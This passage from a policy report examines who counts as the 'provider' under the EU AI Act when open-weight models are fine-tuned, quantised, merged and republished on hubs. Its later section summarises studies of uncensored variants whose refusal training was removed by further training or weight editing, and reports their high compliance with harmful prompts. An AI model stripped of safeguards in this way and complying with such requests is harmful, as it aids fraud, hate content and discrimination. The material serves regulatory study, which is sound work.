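# Who Counts as the Provider When Open-Weight Models Are Forked Thousands of Times

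## Open weights, modified copies and the legal idea of a provider

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and change. The parameters, or weights, are the numbers that training adjusts to improve the model's performance, and a current language model has billions of them. To run the model on a private machine, a person mainly needs the weights and a description of how they connect, called the architecture. People who download weights often change them and publish the result on a model hub, a website such as Hugging Face or Civitai that hosts models for download. The modified copy is called a derivative, or fork, and the model it came from is its base model.

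The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, adopted in 2024 and amended in July 2026, places most of its duties on the "provider", which is roughly whoever develops a model or an AI product and puts it on the market under their own name. This definition suits a company that trains a model, builds a chatbot around it and runs the chatbot on its own servers. It is harder to apply when one organisation trains the model, unrelated developers alter and republish it, and a business with no connection to any of them builds a product on one of the copies.

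### What publishing the weights allows

Training is the expensive part of making a model. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a policy paper on open-weight AI, explains that this expense produces the weights, which determine how the model behaves. A developer can publish the weights and keep back the training data and code, so an open-weight model is not necessarily open source. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes several levels of access. Customers can fine-tune OpenAI's GPT-5 through the company's own interface without holding the weights. Anyone can download the weights of Meta's Llama 4 or DeepSeek's R1. A few developers release weights, data and code with no restrictions on use.

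What the recipient may lawfully do depends on the licence. According to *Openness in AI and downstream governance* (2025), licences frequently let outside firms run a model commercially, host it on infrastructure of their choice, integrate it with other services and fine-tune it.

A developer that releases a model's weights gives up control of the model. A company that hosts its own model can watch how people use it, cut off abusers, update the safeguards or withdraw the model. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), which argues against open release of the most capable systems, points out that a developer can do none of this with a downloaded copy, and that other people can alter and redistribute the copy without the developer's knowledge. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) notes that a modifier can undo the safeguards in any model's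 weights with enough further training, so protective techniques can at best make the job laborious.

### How a copy changes

A hypothetical chain of five companies illustrates the kinds of modification. Company A trains a 27-billion-parameter language model and publishes the weights.

The most familiar way to change such a model is fine-tuning, or further training on additional data. A hospital group might train A's model further on discharge letters, shifting the weights a little so that the model writes better letters. Many modifiers leave the original weights unchanged and train an adapter, a small file of extra weights loaded alongside the base model. In the common type, called a LoRA, the software adds the product of two narrow tables, *U* and *V*, to a large table of weights *W* from the base model, giving *W* + *UV*. If *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million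 numbers. Two narrow tables of width 16 together hold about 131,000, less than one per cent of that. The adapter does nothing without its base model, and whoever publishes it need not distribute any of A's weights.

Company B wants a version of A's model that does not decline requests. Developers usually train models to refuse certain requests, such as those for help with serious crimes, but a modifier can weaken or remove this behaviour by training the model further or editing its weights. The result, called an uncensored variant, keeps most of the base model's abilities.

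Company C takes B's variant and quantises it, which means storing each weight at lower numerical precision. At 16 bits per weight, 27 billion weights fill 54 gigabytes. At 4 bits they fill 13.5 gigabytes, so the model fits on a good consumer graphics card. The rounding lowers quality, usually only a little. C has added no data and done no training.

Company D merges C's copy with another model of the same architecture. D would first convert C's rounded weights back to higher precision, though the rounding errors would remain. The simplest merge is a weighted average, which replaces each pair of corresponding weights *x* and *y* with λ*x* + (1 − λ)*y*, where λ is between 0 and 1. This again needs no training, and the merged model can combine skills from both parents. D uploads it under a new name.

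Company E finds that D's merge summarises CVs well, builds a job-screening tool on it, and sells the tool to employers in the EU.

### One manufacturer, one moment

The AI Act takes its central idea from EU product-safety law, which covers products such as toys, lifts and radio equipment. The European Commission's *'Blue Guide' on the implementation of EU product rules 2022* (2022) officially explains those rules. Every product has a manufacturer, meaning whoever makes the product, or has it made, and markets it under their own name or trademark. A supermarket that orders kettles from a factory and sells them under its own brand is legally the manufacturer. It can subcontract the work but remains responsible, and it must hold the documents showing that the kettle meets the rules. The manufacturer must also understand the product's design and construction, even if someone else designed it.

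The manufacturer's duties fall due when the product is first supplied on the EU market. The Blue Guide calls this placing on the market and describes it as "the most decisive point in time". By then the manufacturer must have assessed the risks, completed the conformity assessment (the procedure for showing that a product meets its legal requirements), drawn up the technical file and put its name and address on the product so that authorities can contact it if something goes wrong. The product can then pass from warehouse to shop to buyer without anyone repeating this work.

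Under product law, a person who makes important changes to a product must check whether the result counts as a new product. If it does, that person becomes the manufacturer and must put it through a full conformity assessment, though they may reuse old tests for aspects that the change did not affect. A modified product sold under a name other than the original manufacturer's always counts as new. On a model hub, a derivative normally appears under the uploader's account name, so applying this rule literally would make a great many uploaders manufacturers. For AI models, the Commission instead treats a modifier as a provider only if the change is significant. Its indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing that went into training the original.

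### Provider, market and commercial activity

Article 3 of the AI Act defines a provider, and the law firm Osborne Clarke reproduces the definition in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the Act as it now stands. A provider is a person, company or public body that develops a general-purpose AI model or an AI system, or has someone else develop it, and then places it on the market under its own name or trademark. For AI systems, putting the system into service under one's own name also counts in place of placing it on the market, even if nobody else ever buys it.

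Placing a system or model on the market means making it available in the EU for the first time. Making it available means supplying it there for distribution or use "in the course of a commercial activity", whether or not anyone pays. A free upload can therefore be a commercial act, which matters for open-weight models because nearly all of them are free to download.

The AI Act does not define commercial activity. The best guidance is in the Commission's Blue Guide, which describes it as supplying goods in a business-related context. Non-profit bodies can meet that description. Each case is judged on how regularly someone supplies the product, what the product is and what the supplier intends, and occasional supplies by charities or hobbyists generally fall outside. If Company C gives away quantised models to advertise its paid hosting service, it is probably engaged in a commercial activity.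 A student who uploads one merge for fun probably is not. The criteria give no clear answer for people who publish new derivatives every week, for no money, under a pseudonym, because they supply regularly but may not be running a business.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) apply these terms to AI. They do not bind courts or companies, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. A developer who uploads a general-purpose model to a repository that someone else hosts is the provider, and the host is not. The first upload to a public hub for direct download on the EU market counts as placing the model on the market. The guidelines refer to the Blue Guide for questions of detail, but its rules fit AI models imperfectly. The Blue Guide applies the concept of placing on the market to each individual unit, so every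 kettle is placed on the market once, whereas a file of weights has no units and anyone can copy it without limit. Under the Blue Guide, a website's accessibility from an EU country is also not enough to show that an online offer targets buyers there. Authorities would otherwise look for signs such as a delivery address or payment, but most downloads from a hub involve neither.

### Models and systems

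The Act has separate rules for models and for systems. According to *Recital 97* in the Act's explanatory preamble, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a model is an essential component of an AI system but becomes a system only when further components, such as a user interface, are added. Company A's weights are a model, while Company E's screening tool is a system that combines a model with an upload page, instructions to the model and a ranked list of applicants.

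Most cases are as clear as that, but the boundary between a model and a system is poorly defined. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) reviewed academic papers, standards and regulatory documents and found 83 definitions of "AI system" and 43 of "AI model", counting related terms in each case. The Act defines "AI system" and "general-purpose AI model" but not "model". Sun and colleagues propose that a model consists of trained parameters and architecture, and that a system adds other components, including an interface for inputs and outputs. Even with this definition, they had to consider prompts, filters and fine-tuning adapters one at a time to decide whether each belonged to the model or the system. The distinction can affect who is held legally responsible. In the Chinese AlienChat case, which they discuss, a court convicted the developers of a chatbot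 application of producing obscene material. It placed the fault with them rather than with the underlying model because it found that system-level components had drawn out the behaviour.

Conformity assessment applies only to AI systems. Article 3 defines it as the process of demonstrating that a *high-risk* system meets the Act's requirements, which include risk management, suitable training and testing data, and technical documentation. High-risk systems are, broadly, those that serve as safety components of already regulated products and those intended for a list of sensitive uses. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) explains that recruitment is one of those uses. E's tool would be hard to exempt, because the Act exempts some systems that pose little risk but never one that profiles people. The 2026 amendment postponed the dates for these rules, as *The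 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* records, but did not change who has to meet them. The term "substantial modification" also applies only to systems. It means a change, made after a system is on the market and not foreseen in its conformity assessment, that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose.

General-purpose models were absent from the original draft of the Act, and lawmakers added them after generative AI had spread, according to *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, a scholarly introduction to the law. The category covers models that can competently perform a wide range of tasks and that others can build into their own products. As a rule of thumb, the Commission's guidelines include any model that generates language, or images or video from text, and took more than 10^23 FLOP (arithmetic operations) to train, which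 is about what developers typically use for a model with one billion parameters. Training compute grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, so if A used a similar amount of data, its 27-billion-parameter model took about 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP. That is well above the threshold for the category, but below the 10^25 FLOP above which the Act presumes a model to carry "systemic risk".

The provider of a general-purpose model has no conformity assessment to perform. The European Commission's question-and-answer page on the guidelines lists what the provider must do instead:

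- keep technical documentation for the authorities
- give information to companies that build systems on the model
- adopt a policy for complying with copyright law
- publish a summary of the training content
- if based outside the EU, appoint a representative there

A free and open-source release can exempt a provider from the two documentation duties and the need for a representative, but not from the copyright policy or the training summary. Providers of systemic-risk models don't get this exemption. They must also evaluate their models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Only the Commission enforces the rules for general-purpose models, and it has been able to impose fines since August 2026.

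The phrase "provider-centred conformity assessment" only loosely describes how the Act treats open-weight models. The Act's rules for models and for high-risk systems both depend on identifying a provider, but it requires an assessment before release only for high-risk systems, and most of what model hubs host is not a system.

### Who is the provider?

Company A seems clearly to be the provider of the general-purpose model it trained and published under its own name. It is harder to say whether A is in any sense the provider of what B, C and D go on to publish, since it cannot recall the weights and may never learn that those companies exist.

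Company B used very little computing power to remove the behaviour that A's safety training was meant to produce. The Act does not directly settle whether the law should consider the computing power B used or the effect of the change, because it does not specify when someone who modifies a general-purpose model becomes its provider. The Commission acknowledges this gap in its guidelines.

C's case depends on who quantised the model. If A had quantised its own model, the Commission would treat the smaller version as the same model at a later stage of its life, but the guidelines leave room for a different answer when an outsider does it. If C is a provider, its file behaves almost exactly like B's. If C is not, it is unclear who is responsible for the version that people with ordinary computers will download.

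D merged two models, which may come from different original developers, and either may itself be a derivative. Which one counts as the original when measuring D's change?

There is little doubt that E is the provider of the screening tool, because it is selling a high-risk system under its own name. It may not be able to do what a provider must, though. The tool's training, validation and testing data have to be relevant and sufficiently representative, but most of the training happened at A, some at B, and an unknown amount in the other half of D's merge. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* describes a similar problem for companies that build on proprietary models, where the obstacles are trade secrets and contracts. Unlike those companies, E has the weights. But it has no contract with A beyond a licence, may know D only as an account name, and would have to trace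 the model back through three strangers to find out what it was trained on.

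## How many modified copies exist, who publishes them and how well their origins are recorded

Hugging Face, the largest model hub, held more than 3 million public models at the end of November 2026, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face最新报告* (2026), a Chinese news article on the hub's autumn report. At least several hundred thousand of them are derivatives. Most derivatives were modified directly from a well-known base model. Only a small minority come from chains as long as the one behind Company E's screening tool, but that minority still includes thousands of models.

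*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) is the most thorough reconstruction of which models descended from which. It is based on the public records of the 1.86 million models then on Hugging Face.

### Family trees

Every model on Hugging Face has a structured record that holds its name (which includes the uploader's account name), upload date, task, number of downloads and tags. One kind of tag names the base model and how the new model derives from it, whether as a fine-tune, an adapter, a quantisation or a merge. Laufer and colleagues treated each of these tags as a link from a parent model to its child and joined the links into family trees.

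One example is the family tree of Granite 3.1, an IBM language model, which contains 147 models and spans five generations. IBM's original has eighteen children, five of them fine-tunes and thirteen quantised copies. Only two of the eighteen, both fine-tunes, have children of their own, but one of those has many.

Many of the trees are broad and shallow, with one original model and many direct copies. A few are very deep, with some models nearly 40 generations below the root. Depth alone does not show whether many people made the successive versions or one person uploaded them all.

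The study's appendix reports 191,072 links between a parent model and its fine-tune. In 40,922 of them the parent was itself a fine-tune of a third model, and in 10,965 the line went back at least one step further. By these counts, about a fifth of the recorded fine-tunes were two or more steps from the start of their line, and about 6 per cent were three or more. The counts leave out adapters, quantisations and merges, so they would miss a chain like Company E's, which contains a quantisation and a merge.

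Adapters are a more common kind of derivative than fine-tunes. *hf derivatives monthly*, an undated table on Hugging Face, covers about 424,000 derivatives for the 20 organisations whose models other people modify most. Of these, 53 per cent are adapters, 39 per cent fine-tunes and 6 per cent quantised copies. For Black Forest Labs, which makes image generators, 37,779 of 38,823 derivatives are adapters. The typical "modified copy" is therefore a small add-on file rather than a copy of the model, and the user normally downloads the base model separately from the original developer's page.

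### Why the counts differ

Qwen, the model family of the Chinese company Alibaba, has more recorded derivatives than any other, and published totals for 2026 range from 113,000 to more than 300,000. In March, Hugging Face (2026) counted more than 113,000. Constellation Research, a technology analyst firm, quotes a figure of 151,448 from Hugging Face's August report. In August, Alibaba told the press that the number was above 300,000 (Rai, 2026, *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google*).

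The hub's own figures rose because the number of derivatives grew. Hugging Face reported in August that people were adding between 180 and 210 Qwen derivatives a day. At that pace, the total would have reached about 172,000 by the end of November, and 凤凰网 reported over 170,000 for that date. If officials spent fifteen minutes on each new Qwen derivative, they would need about nine people working full time to cover this one model family on one hub.

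Alibaba's figure of 300,000 is twice Hugging Face's for the same month, so growth cannot explain the difference. CCPIT, China's trade-promotion council, contrasts the 300,000 with the number "on Hugging Face alone", which suggests that Alibaba included other hubs. One of them is probably ModelScope, a Chinese hub that Alibaba runs. Rai's article does not describe how Alibaba counted, so this explanation is a guess.

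Even on a single hub, the number of modified copies depends on how they are counted. Hugging Face said in its March report that its total for Qwen derivatives would pass 200,000 if it included every model with a Qwen tag. Part of the gap between the two totals probably comes from intermediaries. Unsloth, a community account, publishes quantised and ready-to-train versions of other developers' models, many of them Qwen's, and in August Hugging Face ranked it as the third-largest source of derivatives, after Qwen and Google. If someone trains an adapter on Unsloth's version of a Qwen model, the adapter counts as an Unsloth derivative when only its immediate parent is considered, but as a Qwen derivative when it is traced back to the original model.

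Lambert and Brand (2026), in *The ATOM Report*, count more strictly. They track about 1,500 prominent language models and include a derivative only if its tag names one of these and it has more than five downloads. They also leave out models merely converted to GGUF or MLX, two formats for running models on personal computers. By this count, 69 per cent of new derivatives in February 2026 were based on Qwen models, up from 1 per cent in January 2024. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a short digest of the August report, reports 28,531 GGUF conversions of Qwen models alone, of which Qwen published 54.

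Excluding converted copies makes sense for Lambert and Brand, who want to know which models developers build on, because converting a file shows little about that. It would make less sense for a regulator, since many people run converted copies at home and someone other than the original developer published nearly all of them.

All of these totals include some junk uploads. Lambert and Brand attribute an odd peak in June 2024 mostly to spam that got through their filter. Software now adds to the volume too. In September 2026, according to 凤凰网, clients that identified themselves as AI agents created about one in seven new repositories (uploaded items such as models or datasets) on Hugging Face. An agent that uploads a derivative acts through someone's account, but the account holder may never have looked at the model.

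### Few models get most of the downloads

Most of these uploads are rarely downloaded. In its March report, Hugging Face calculated that the 200 most downloaded models, about 0.01 per cent of the total, accounted for 49.6 per cent of all downloads, while about half of all models had fewer than 200 downloads each. The August figures, as reported by The AI Wire, were more extreme, with 85.6 per cent of models having fewer than 200 lifetime downloads and 1.5 per cent of repositories accounting for 99.2 per cent of the downloads.

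The two reports cannot both be right about the share of little-used models if they define it the same way. Half of the roughly 2.5 million models on the hub in March is about 1.25 million little-used models, while 85.6 per cent of the 2.96 million in August is 2.5 million. A model's lifetime downloads cannot fall, so the increase would have to come from new uploads, but the hub gained only about half a million models between January and the end of July. The August figure fits better with the other evidence on concentration, but on either figure at least half of uploads hardly matter to anyone except their authors.

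A regulator with few staff could cover about half of all downloads by looking at 200 repositories. Covering nearly all downloads would mean looking at about 44,000 repositories, or 1.5 per cent of the 2.96 million.

The most popular models are mostly older and smaller than the ones that worry people. The AI Wire notes that none of the 25 most downloaded models dates from 2026, and thirteen date from 2022. The leader, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, is a small model that converts sentences into lists of numbers so that a search engine can compare them. Friedman found in *Reading Hugging Face's Download Distribution as a Signal About Compute Markets* that it had 9.1 per cent of downloads among the 3,000 most downloaded models in July 2026. Models with fewer than a billion parameters account for 83 per cent of all-time downloads, and models with more than 100 billion for 1 per cent. Since the Commission's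 indicative threshold for a general-purpose model corresponds to roughly a billion parameters, most downloads are probably of models outside that category. The match is rough because the threshold is set in training compute, and a developer can push a small model over it by training on a great deal of data.

A regulator that picked repositories by downloads would therefore spend much of its time on harmless search components. Picking them by users' "likes" would produce a different list, because only one repository is in the top 25 by both measures.

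### More of the downloads come from outsiders

The best long-run evidence suggests that a few large companies no longer control what people use, even though downloads are concentrated. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) assembled the weekly download history of 851,000 models from June 2020 to August 2025, covering 2.2 billion downloads. Hugging Face summarises the results in its March report. Independent or unaffiliated developers accounted for 17 per cent of downloads before 2022 and 39 per cent in 2025, and at times for more than half. Over the same period, industry's share fell from around 70 per cent to about 37 per cent.

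Hugging Face describes the newcomers as individuals and small collectives who quantise, adapt and redistribute base models, and who now decide a meaningful part of what ordinary users can run. In Section 1's terms, they are more often Company C than Company A. C has no influence over what A released, but it chooses which version of A's model fits on a home computer, and it may be the only supplier of that version the user encounters.

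Both findings can be true because one is about how many repositories share the downloads and the other is about who owns those repositories. A hobbyist's quantised copy of a famous model can easily be one of the few thousand files that people download in large numbers.

Accounts with no company behind them now supply over a third of downloads. Their growth is a problem for the AI Act because the test of commercial activity is hardest to apply to unaffiliated accounts that publish regularly. Nobody seems to have measured how many of these accounts earn money from their work through donations, paid hosting or consultancy.

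### What a download count measures

Lambert and Brand explain that Hugging Face counts any web request for a model's files as a download, including one from an automated script. If a company's software fetches all-MiniLM-L6-v2 again each time a programmer runs a test, each fetch adds to the total. Lambert and Brand consider the inflation worst for small models, which programmers use as stand-ins when testing software.

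Other practices lower the download count. A firm that downloads a model once and keeps a copy on its own servers adds one to the total, however much it uses the copy. Cloud services that store models for their customers have the same effect, and downloads from ModelScope and other hubs are not counted at all. If Company E downloaded D's merge once and used it to rank 100,000 job applicants, the total would rise by one, the same as if a student had downloaded it to experiment.

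The hub also counts downloads separately for each repository, so the original developer's page can seriously understate how many people use its model. *Hugging Face Hub · Release Report* (2026), which covers models released in June and July, lists 1.79 million downloads for the official GGUF repository of a model called Ornith, in addition to those on the model's main page. But adapters inflate the base model's count, because someone who wants an adapter usually has to download the base model too.

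Lambert and Brand defend downloads as a guide to broad trends because other usage data move in the same direction. They compared downloads with traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to models hosted by many companies, and Chinese models overtook American ones on both measures in 2025. The rankings of individual developers differed. Qwen dominates downloads, largely through its small models, while DeepSeek had the largest share of OpenRouter's open-model traffic in January 2026, at 31.1 per cent. Downloads can show that one model family is spreading faster than another, but they are a poor basis for a legal threshold, such as a rule that applied to any derivative with more than 10,000 downloads, because anyone could cross it by accident or with a short script.

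### Licences drift and documentation thins out

A derivative usually carries its own licence label, and Laufer and colleagues compared the labels of parent and child models across 320,065 links. The licence changed on 14.98 per cent of them, or about 48,000. These changes follow a pattern, since a single ordering of the 20 most common licences predicted the direction of 84 per cent of them. Earlier models in a family tend to have licences that restrict what users may do, and later ones tend to have licences that impose few conditions or mainly require derivatives to stay open.

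Google's licence for its Gemma models obliges anyone who distributes a derivative to pass on a copy of the agreement, and it forbids certain uses, including sexual chatbots. People who publish Gemma derivatives under a different licence most often choose Apache 2.0 or MIT, which contain no such provisions. Some models whose licence forbade commercial use also have descendants under MIT, which explicitly allows people to sell copies.

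Their data show that licence labels changed, not that anyone breached a contract. Some parent models' licences allow derivatives to use other licences, and some uploaders probably pick MIT from a menu without thinking about it. But a modifier cannot normally give away someone else's rights, so a person who relies on the label of a Gemma derivative may be bound by terms that appear nowhere on its page. The researchers infer that the appeal of openness outweighs the fear of legal enforcement. That seems fair, although carelessness would produce much the same pattern.

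License labels also matter for the AI Act's open-source exemption. If a base model's restriction disappears from the label two generations later, the derivative can appear to qualify even though the base model's terms might rule that out.

A model is documented mainly in its model card, a free-form page where the uploader can describe the training data, intended uses, test results and known risks. About two-thirds of the models in the study had a card, with a median length of 238 words. Almost all models in family trees had one, so the models without cards mostly had no recorded relatives. Within the trees, a parent's card was on average about twice as long as its child's, a difference of about 5,000 characters.

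About 30 per cent of derivatives had cards containing the phrase "automatically generated" or a close equivalent. Laufer and colleagues found these phrases only among fine-tunes and adapters, which suggests that the training software writes the text. The software can record the name of the base model it loaded, which a hurried person may forget to do. But it has no information about why someone made the model, what they left out of the training data or whether anyone should use the model to screen CVs.

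E, at the end of the chain, has the heaviest duties under the AI Act, but the model cards closest to E are the most likely to be short and generic.

### Missing parents and multiple parents

All of this work on family trees depends on the uploader naming the base model. Laufer and colleagues count only links that appear in the records, and they state this as a limitation. They even treat two sizes of the same Qwen release, with 0.5 and 1.8 billion parameters, as unrelated, because neither names the other as its base. (In this case the records may be correct, as a developer often trains each size separately.)

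Nobody knows how many derivatives have no recorded parent. A model without a parent tag might be an original, a student's test file or a renamed copy of a famous model, and the record looks the same in each case. Honest people forget to add the tag, but someone who has broken a licence or wants to pass off another person's model as their own has a reason to omit it. The data are therefore likely to have the largest gaps where an investigator would most want an answer, and a study based on tags will tend to make the hub look more orderly than it is.

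Merges cause a different problem because they have more than one parent, even when the records are perfect. D's model is a weighted average of C's copy and one other model, so every number in it depends on both, and neither is the "real" original. Each parent has its own licence, training data and developer. If the second parent is itself a merge of two models, D's model combines three. After ten rounds of pairwise merging, a model could in principle have 2^10, or 1,024, ancestors ten steps back.

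A model family with merges is a directed acyclic graph, a network whose links all run from older models to newer ones and so never form a loop. A tree is the special case in which each model has at most one parent. For measurements that only work on trees, such as depth, Laufer and colleagues kept only the first-listed parent of each merge. This is reasonable for statistics, as their sample contained far fewer merges than other derivatives. Assigning legal duties this way would be arbitrary, because the order of a list in a settings file would decide who counted as the original developer. The table *hf derivatives monthly* shows no merges at all for its 20 organisations, evidently because whoever compiled it did not identify them.

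If merging becomes more popular, the authors expect that separate model families could join into one network containing nearly every model on the hub. A model would then often descend from a long list of base models.

### Working out ancestry from the weights

When records are missing or unreliable, a model's weights can provide evidence of its origin. Fine-tuning starts from the base model's weights and usually changes each one only slightly. Models trained separately from scratch start from different random numbers, so their weights do not correspond, even if the models have the same architecture and similar abilities. An investigator can compare two models by adding up the squared differences between weights in the same positions. A total close to zero is strong evidence that one model descends from the other, or that both descend from a third.

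Different modifications also leave different traces. If someone builds a LoRA adapter permanently into a model, each large table changes by *UV*, apart from rounding, so two narrow tables are enough to reproduce every difference. Quantisation moves each weight by no more than about half a rounding step. For a merge by weighted average, an investigator who has both suspected parents can recover the proportions. If corresponding weights are 0.40 in one parent, 0.10 in the other and 0.31 in the merge, then the first parent's share is λ = (0.31 − 0.10) / (0.40 − 0.10) = 0.7. A result from one weight is not evidence of a merge, but the same 0.7 across billions of weights could hardly be a coincidence.

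This kind of comparison has two main weaknesses. The investigator has to guess which models to compare, and the distance between two models is the same in both directions, so it does not show which one is the parent. *Charting and Navigating Hugging Face's Model Atlas* (Horwitz et al., 2025) deals with this by adding assumptions about how people normally work. It maps the documented part of Hugging Face, in a dataset of 1.1 million models, and proposes a method for filling in the undocumented part. The method assumes, among other things, that parents usually appear before their children and that quantised models rarely have children. The first assumption fails for old models, because Hugging Face only began to log upload dates in March 2022 and gave every earlier model the same date. The second would fail for D, who merged a quantised copy.

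An investigator without access to the weights can compare the models' outputs instead. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a test that gives two models the same prompts and measures how often their outputs match. Unrelated models sometimes match because they have all learned ordinary language, so the test checks whether the suspected pair matches significantly more often than unrelated models do. On two benchmarks with over 600 models, 90 to 95 per cent of the pairs it flagged were actually related, and it found 80 to 90 per cent of the related pairs. A regulator could in principle run such a test on E's screening tool from outside, but it would be much harder because E's interface returns ranked applicants, not text.

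Those accuracy figures are good enough to start an inquiry but would be dangerous in a mass search. Suppose a benchmark has 500 related and 500 unrelated pairs, and the test has 85 per cent recall and 92.5 per cent precision. It then finds 425 genuine pairs and raises about 34 false alarms, so it wrongly flags about 7 per cent of unrelated pairs. If only 50 of 1,000 pairs were related, the same test would find about 42 of the related pairs and raise about 65 false alarms, so most of the accusations would be wrong. The models in the benchmarks also had between 30 million and 4 billion parameters, so these results do not directly cover a 27-billion-parameter model like A's.

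Someone who wants to hide a model's origin can make any of these methods harder to use, for instance by training the model further. That costs money and may damage the model, so many people who omit a tag are unlikely to bother. Comparing weights would probably identify the origins of models whose publishers omitted the tag through carelessness, and of a fair number whose publishers omitted it to deceive.

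### What a regulator could find out

Suppose an authority has a complaint about E's tool and wants to trace the model inside it. E can name D's repository, where the authority can see the uploading account, the date, the stated licence and the download count. If D filled in the tags, the authority can identify both parents, and if C and B did the same, it can trace the model back to B and A. It may be able to check each step against the weights, provided nobody has deleted a repository along the way.

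It would then have a list of account names, some of them the names of real companies. Over 30 per cent of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, have verified accounts on Hugging Face. A pseudonymous account has no such link to a legal person, and the structured record has no field for a name or address. A kettle manufacturer, by contrast, must print both on the kettle. The record also does not show whether the uploader was acting commercially.

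The record also has no field for where the downloads came from, although whether the Act applies depends on supply in the EU. Hugging Face evidently has some of this information, because it reported in March that people tend to use models developed in their own region most.

Tags roughly indicate what kind of change a modifier made, but not how much it affected the model's behaviour. An adapter that teaches a model to write sonnets can carry the same tag as one that stops it refusing dangerous requests, although people who publish uncensored variants often choose to advertise the difference.

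There is also no standard field for training compute, which the Commission's indicative test for modifiers depends on. To apply the test to B, the authority would need to know how many operations A and B each used. B may never have calculated its figure, and A may not have published its own.

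## Evidence from uncensored and deepfake variants

A derivative's record on a model hub reveals little about how the model behaves. Researchers have looked more closely at two kinds of derivative that raise obvious concerns: uncensored language models, and image models adapted to depict real people. They have good evidence that modifiers can undo a safeguard or add a harmful ability at very little cost, but much weaker evidence on how many people are harmed as a result.

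### Testing uncensored variants

In *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, Sokhansanj (2025) searched Hugging Face for language models whose names, tags or model cards contained words such as "uncensored" that advertise missing safeguards. By 9 September 2025 the search had found 8,608 repositories from 1,303 accounts. Together they had about 43 million recorded downloads, compared with 38 million for one ordinary model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

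Sokhansanj could not test thousands of models, so he chose 20 modified ones, favouring large and recent models from each base family, and five unmodified models for comparison. Each model received 50 prompts, including requests for a phishing script aimed at elderly people, an essay denying the Holocaust and a chatbot reply refusing service to someone with a Tibetan name. Nearly all were plain requests, without tricks to get around the model's safeguards. GPT-5 sorted the answers into categories. On a sample of 300 answers, it agreed with Sokhansanj 99.7 per cent of the time about whether the model had complied.

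On average, the unmodified models complied with 19.2 per cent of the requests and the modified ones with 80.0 per cent. For prompts seeking harmful instructions, compliance rose from almost nothing to more than 75 per cent. One unmodified model complied with 39 per cent of requests, while the other four averaged about 14 per cent.

Model size made no clear difference to compliance. A variant with about 14 billion parameters ranked sixth, above many larger ones, and the second most compliant model was a copy quantised to 5 bits per weight. The test covered twenty models from different families, modified in different ways, so it could have detected only a strong relationship. But it shows that some models small enough to run on a good home computer comply as readily as much larger ones.

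The keyword search probably missed variants whose publishers avoid such words, and it also caught models that may have kept their safeguards, because "roleplay" was a search term. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), by the AI security firm 10a Labs, ran a similar search with different keywords and discarded 30.3 per cent of the results as irrelevant. Sokhansanj also did not compare each variant with its own base model, because the study had only five unmodified models for 20 variants from many families.

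The 80 per cent figure measures how willing the models were to answer, not the harm their answers could cause. The scoring counted partial answers as compliance, and nobody checked whether the instructions would work. Some prompts were "unsafe" only under a particular country's rules. One asked for a poem praising Tibetan independence or Taiwan's sovereignty, which Chinese content rules forbid but which is lawful in the EU.

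Sokhansanj also states that modified models perform about as well as the originals on ordinary tasks, but the experiment used only unsafe prompts and so did not test this. *Guardrails Under Test*, an article on terrorist misuse of AI models, reports that removing refusals from the largest models is not certain to work and can measurably damage their performance.

Compliance rose least for prompts about bias. One of these asked the model to adjust a job applicant's "cultural fit" score because of a Muslim-sounding name, which is close to what Company E's screening tool could do to a real applicant. The smaller rise is mildly reassuring for E, but it doesn't replace testing the merge E uses.

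Five accounts received 60.6 per cent of the recorded downloads and twenty received 85.8 per cent. (The paper's abstract attributes the first figure to the top 5 per cent of accounts, which would be about 65, but the results section makes clear that it refers to five accounts.) Judging by their names, most of the leading publishers are individuals or small teams. Using British company records, Sokhansanj could only tentatively identify the person behind one of the best-known accounts.

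### Finding variants through their relatives

In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) looked for uncensored models with less reliance on publishers' labels. They collected 17,104 language models from Hugging Face and 1,309 datasets used to train them, and linked each model to its base models and training data. They labelled a few thousand models and datasets by hand and trained a neural network to infer the rest from the models and datasets linked to them. A model built on an uncensored base and trained further on toxic text is probably uncensored too, even if its model card doesn't mention it.

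By July 2025 this method had identified 11,598 uncensored models. On the hand-labelled models it was right almost 99 per cent of the time, compared with 74 per cent for a keyword search. The comparison makes the new method look somewhat better than it is, because the labelled models were ones whose descriptions were clear enough for a person to classify.

The total includes models that fall outside this report's definition of an uncensored variant, because Lin and colleagues count any model without proper safeguards, including original base models that never had any. The most downloaded model on their list, with nearly 20 million downloads, is Mistral 7B, which its developer published without a moderation mechanism. Another 74.5 per cent of the total are compressed copies, nearly all quantised.

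Unlike Sokhansanj, Lin and colleagues compared derivatives with their own base models. They took 12 derivatives made by each of four methods, sent them and their base models 55 harmful prompts, and recorded how often each model answered without a typical refusal phrase.

| How the publisher made the derivative | Base models that answered | Derivatives that answered |
|---|---|---|
| Further training | 20.6% | 77.6% |
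| Direct editing of weights | 12.5% | 68.0% |
| Merging | 62.5% | 65.8% |
| Compression, mostly quantisation | 71.9% | 68.1% |

The samples are small, and searching for stock phrases is a crude way to detect refusals, but these limitations can't explain differences as large as those in the top two rows. The bottom row supports the earlier assumption about Company C, that a quantised copy of an uncensored model remains uncensored. The merges had high rates because many of their parents already lacked safeguards. D could therefore have inherited B's change through C's copy without intending to, and the second parent might have restored some refusals or removed more.

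### How fast the number is growing

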